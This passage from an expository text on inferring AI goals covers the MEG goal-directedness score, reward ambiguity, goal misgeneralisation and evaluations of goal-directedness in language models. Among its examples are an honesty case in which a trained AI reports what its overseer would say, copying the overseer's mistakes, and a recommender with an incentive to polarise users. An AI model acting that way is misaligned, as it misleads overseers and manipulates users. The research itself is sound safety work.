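The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its policy approaches the optimal one.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The hypothetical utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best predictor has β = log 2, which gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50, and a coin toss gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

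The score measures evidence. At 0.69, each observed choice is twice as probable under the hypothesis as under coin-tossing, so ten choices together are about 1,000 times as probable under it.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we rescale the utility or add a constant to it, and that it is zero for any utility the decision can't affect. The score is also unsigned, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than random, but use the simpler unsigned version.

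### The recommender's scores

These are the scores of the recommender's four policies, with clicks, matches or opinion as the hypothetical utility:

| Policy | Clicks (C) | Matches (M) | Opinion (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the interest (D = S) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always political | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always neutral | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Oppose the interest (D = 1 − S) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The trained policy gets the maximum score for both clicks and matches, since it is the only optimal policy for each. It scores zero for opinion because an agent that cared only about opinion would treat both groups of users alike. Knowing only that, we could at best predict that each user has a 50% chance of getting a political post, which is no better than random guessing.

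Opinion scores zero whether the recommender's utility is clicks or matches, but it has an instrumental control incentive only if the utility is clicks. The score measures whether opinion is a final target, so the zero doesn't show that opinion is unimportant to the recommender, and it doesn't answer our question of whether opinion is a means to another target.

The second row shows that the training objective can score lower than another utility. If training for clicks ends with the policy "always political", as in an earlier example, clicks score 0.21. Among the policies with the same click rate, the most random one shows political posts to 92% of interested users and 42% of uninterested ones, so it predicts the policy's behaviour badly for the uninterested users. The opinion utility predicts it perfectly for both groups, so an analyst who compared the scores would conclude that the recommender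 is trying to change people's opinions.

### When the utility is unknown

Often nobody has a single utility in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of suspecting that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences without knowing in which direction. They extend the definition to a class of utilities, such as all functions of a chosen set of target variables, by taking the highest score in the class.

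With opinion as the only target, the policy D = S scores 0 whatever the utility function. But the target set may include variables that the decision can't affect, such as the user's initial interest. Adding interest raises the score to 0.69 for the same policy, because D = S is the only optimal policy for the utility "1 if O = S, and 0 otherwise", which depends only on interest and opinion. On this hypothesis, the recommender's goal is for interested users to be polarised and uninterested users not to be.

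A policy can also score high for a variable that is only a means to its goal. Suppose matching had no effect on clicks, so that posts affected them only by changing opinions. The best policy for clicks would be "always political", and it would score 0.69 for opinion as well. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of intermediate variables blocks every path between the decision and the target, the policy scores at least as high for those variables as for the target (Theorem 4.1). They call these variables pseudo-terminal goals, because a high score doesn't show whether a variable is a means or a final goal. The theorem doesn't apply to the original recommender, where the post also affects clicks directly.

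Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the target is its own action and the class of utilities is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

They tested the method in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows it towards the edge. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 for any other square. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the last column, and scored the optimal policy for each goal size. For the unknown utility, they searched over functions that a small neural network could represent.

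| Length of the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Best score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, apart from a small rise at the end, because more policies do well by accident. The best score found by the search stays high. The optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real reward does. In this experiment, then, the utility that best predicts a policy is narrower than the one for which the experimenters made it optimal. (In the first row the search did worse than the actual reward, which is possible because it guarantees only a lower bound.)

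In a second experiment, the agent took random moves some of the time. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward, while the search found a utility that scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the step 3 policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to go towards the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

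MEG has one advantage over the adaptation test in the previous section, which finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes mechanism variables. MEG gives the same score with or without them. But MEG measures predictive accuracy only in the situations where the policy currently operates. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing behaviour under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that correlate with them, but leave this to future work.

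### Many utilities for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes this case but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader's notes on the paper, explains.

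MEG avoids both problems. A constant utility predicts the policy's behaviour no better than random choice does, so it scores zero, and dividing the click utility by a million doesn't change its score. The tie between clicks and matches is harder to break.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when it matters that several rewards fit the same data. The data are sufficient to answer a question if any two rewards that would produce the same data, even with unlimited observations, also lead to the same answer.

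Suppose the data are the recommender's policy. Clicks and matches both give D = S, so it doesn't matter which utility is correct when choosing a policy to copy in the same environment. But the data are insufficient to determine whether the recommender has an incentive to influence opinion, because the two utilities give different answers. Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object, so no statistic calculated from the policy alone can distinguish the two utilities.

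They catalogue changes to a reward that leave behaviour as it was. The best known is potential shaping, which replaces a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state (zero at terminal states) and γ is the discount on future rewards. The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run these terms cancel except for the one at the start, which no policy can influence, so the optimal policies stay the same in every environment.

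Another change preserves only the average reward of each action. If a political post polarises half of the users who see it, a reward of 0.6 for each polarised user and a reward of 0.3 for each political post shown have the same average for every choice. Only the first reward gives the recommender a reason to influence opinions, and the averages differ once posts polarise more or less than half of the users who see them.

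The recommender's mistakes may be evidence of its utility. Suppose it shows matching posts to 99% of interested users but only 66% of uninterested ones. A mismatch lowers the click rate by 0.7 for an interested user and by 0.1 for an uninterested one, so an agent that pursued clicks imperfectly would make more mistakes with uninterested users. With β ≈ 6.6, its error rates would be almost exactly these. The MEG score is 0.34 for clicks and 0.23 for matches, since a utility based on matches predicts the same error rate in both groups.

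But a third utility gives 0.7 for matching an interested user, 0.1 for matching an uninterested one and nothing for opinion. It differs from clicks by an amount that depends only on the user's initial interest, which posts can't change, so both utilities rank the two posts in the same order and by the same margin for every user. No record of choices in this environment, flawed or perfect, can distinguish the two utilities, yet opinion has an instrumental control incentive under clicks and none under the third utility.

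### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

We could accept this ambiguity and try only to predict what an AI will do when its circumstances change. Bellot and colleagues show how much past behaviour reveals about this for the kind of AI described earlier, which maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They also assume that the observer has seen the effects of every decision, which excludes the logs of a recommender that always follows D = S. Finally, they assume that the AI learns about the change and chooses again in light of it, which a frozen policy doesn't do.

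In their medical AI example from the discussion of intention, a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the same value. In the training data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Treatment 2 worked for all of them and treatment 1 for half, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 2's average advantage across all patients. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new blood pressure, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 2 none, or the reverse. The AI's estimate of treatment 2's overall advantage could therefore lie anywhere between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

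This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer could rule one out if the known lead were larger than the share of patients about whom the data give no information. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general condition, which is exact because, whenever it fails, two internal models fit all the observations but imply different decisions. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range (Theorem 2). If the AI knows only that some mechanism has changed, and nobody knows how, past behaviour rules out nothing (Theorem 3).

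They also consider what the AI believes about the fairness and harm of its decisions. Any record of behaviour is compatible with an AI that believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. Behaviour does limit how much harm the AI can believe its decisions cause, but only to a range. The printed formula for this range (Theorem 6) seems to contain an error, because it gives a harm of 1 when the chosen treatment and the default both always work, and the harm should then be 0. Replacing the chosen treatment's success rate with its failure rate gives the usual bounds.

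The result most relevant to a guessed utility covers an observer who doesn't know the AI's utility exactly. Suppose the medical AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases measured as "healthy". The lowest possible advantage of treatment 2 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relation between the two ideas of health is unknown, it falls to −1, the lowest value possible, and we can't predict the AI's choice from the observations. These bounds can allow for some error in the hypothesised utility, but only if we know how large the error could be.

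### Goals that coincide during training

Friedl and colleagues call an environment ambiguous between two utilities if both have the same optimal policies under all the conditions used in training. The optimal policies may still differ under other conditions. The recommender's environment is ambiguous between clicks and matches as long as users prefer matching posts and polarisation adds less than 0.4 to the click rate.

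Now suppose users' tastes change, and they click more on posts that don't match their interest. The policy D = S still matches every user's interest, but it earns only 0.25 clicks per user, while the best policy would earn 0.65.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training process may then produce a system that pursues the wrong goal (Lemma 1). Their proof uses an agent that maximises matches in every environment. This agent is also optimal for clicks in all the training environments, so a process that accepts any agent with optimal training behaviour may produce it. When tastes change, the agent keeps maximising matches and does very badly on clicks.

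The lemma shows that this can happen but does not give a probability. It also assumes that training does not favour any optimal agent over another. A real training method might favour one of the two goals, for instance because it is simpler to learn, but the developers would need separate evidence of that.

Their main application is honesty. An AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from an engineer that are always right during training. "Report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward on every example. They differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee that the AI will do the first (Theorem 5.2). The problem is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, because the best-performing agents will be those that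 copy the mistakes (Theorem 5.1). Theorem 5.1 relies on Richens and Everitt's result about world models and shares its restrictions, including that the decision affects the utility only directly. Lemma 1 has no such restriction, so it covers the recommender, whose posts also affect the utility through opinion.

A frozen policy can meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of pursuing the wrong goal by coincidence, because the definition describes which utility the behaviour fits in the new environment. Suppose a platform trained the policy D = S on clicks and then fixed it. After tastes change, the policy is still optimal for matches but very poor for clicks, which is all the definition requires. The recommender then counts as pursuing matches, although it is still following the same rule.

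### Goals stated in the prompt

With language models, it may seem that we can avoid guessing, because users usually tell the model what to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal they are given. Their score is

GD = (𝔼[R_π] − 𝔼[R_{π₀}]) / (max 𝔼[R_{π_c}] − 𝔼[R_{π₀}]),

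where R is performance on the task, π is the model's policy and π₀ chooses at random. The maximum is over all policies π_c with the same relevant capabilities as the model. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, the model was given three to five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement was noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when this was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy and compared them with the towers it built.

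The models dated from early 2025 or before, and most scored below 1. They often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with scores close enough to 1 that the difference might be due to chance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little.

These results describe how a policy responds to a stated goal, but not why. A model might build towers because it has learned to follow instructions, to earn approval or to continue a text in which somebody builds towers, and each of these could produce the same score. The instruction is one of the policy's inputs, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the target must include it before we can fully appreciate how goal-directed such a system is. The utility under test is then "do whatever the prompt asks", which assigns no fixed value to towers.

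A low score is equally hard to interpret. The model may have a goal of its own that competes with the task, such as keeping its answers short. It may lose track of a skill when a task has several steps. Or the experimenters may have overestimated its capabilities, since a model that can estimate heights well in isolation may still be unable to combine that skill with planning.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about capabilities. In its behavioural tests, the agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult and with goals that required intermediate steps, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour. The paper also used probes to look for information about the goal in the model's activations, before and after the model reasoned. Such evidence could in principle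 distinguish two utilities that predict the same choices, but showing that a network represents a goal does not show that it acts for the sake of that goal.

A stated goal is still a better starting point for incentive analysis than an arbitrary guess. Suppose polarisation adds 0.5 to the click rate, and a recommender switches to "always political" when told to maximise clicks and to D = S when told to maximise matches. An operator then has good reason to analyse each mode using the utility in its instruction, and can expect an incentive to influence opinion in the first mode but not in the second.

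### Reasoning from an uncertain utility

A claim such as "if this recommender maximises clicks, it has an incentive to influence opinions" follows from the graph and the functions. It remains true even if the recommender doesn't maximise clicks, and it can be useful before anyone knows whether it does. A platform can use it to identify opinion as a variable to monitor, and to predict that a version able to adapt would polarise more users if polarisation became more profitable. If a fact-check is cheap, the platform might add one even when there is only a modest probability that the recommender maximises clicks.

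If training records lead an auditor to think that the utility is clicks with probability 0.7 and matches with probability 0.3, the auditor can say that opinion has an instrumental control incentive with probability 0.7. Both hypotheses predict the same posts, so that figure depends entirely on the records, and more observations of the policy wouldn't change it.

Dennett's criterion, which justifies attributing a utility because doing so helps with prediction, raises a further difficulty for simple policies. Anyone who knows the rule D = S can already predict every post the frozen recommender will show, in any environment, so attributing a utility cannot improve the predictions. Using clicks or matches as the utility makes them worse, because each implies that the policy would change in some circumstances where the frozen rule stays the same.

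The case for a hypothesised utility is much stronger for a language model or another large network. Its weights also fix a rule, but no one can list its response to every input, so a short description that predicts most of its behaviour is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Testers can also try to refute a hypothesised utility by finding inputs on which it and a rival utility are maximised by different actions, then running the network on those inputs.
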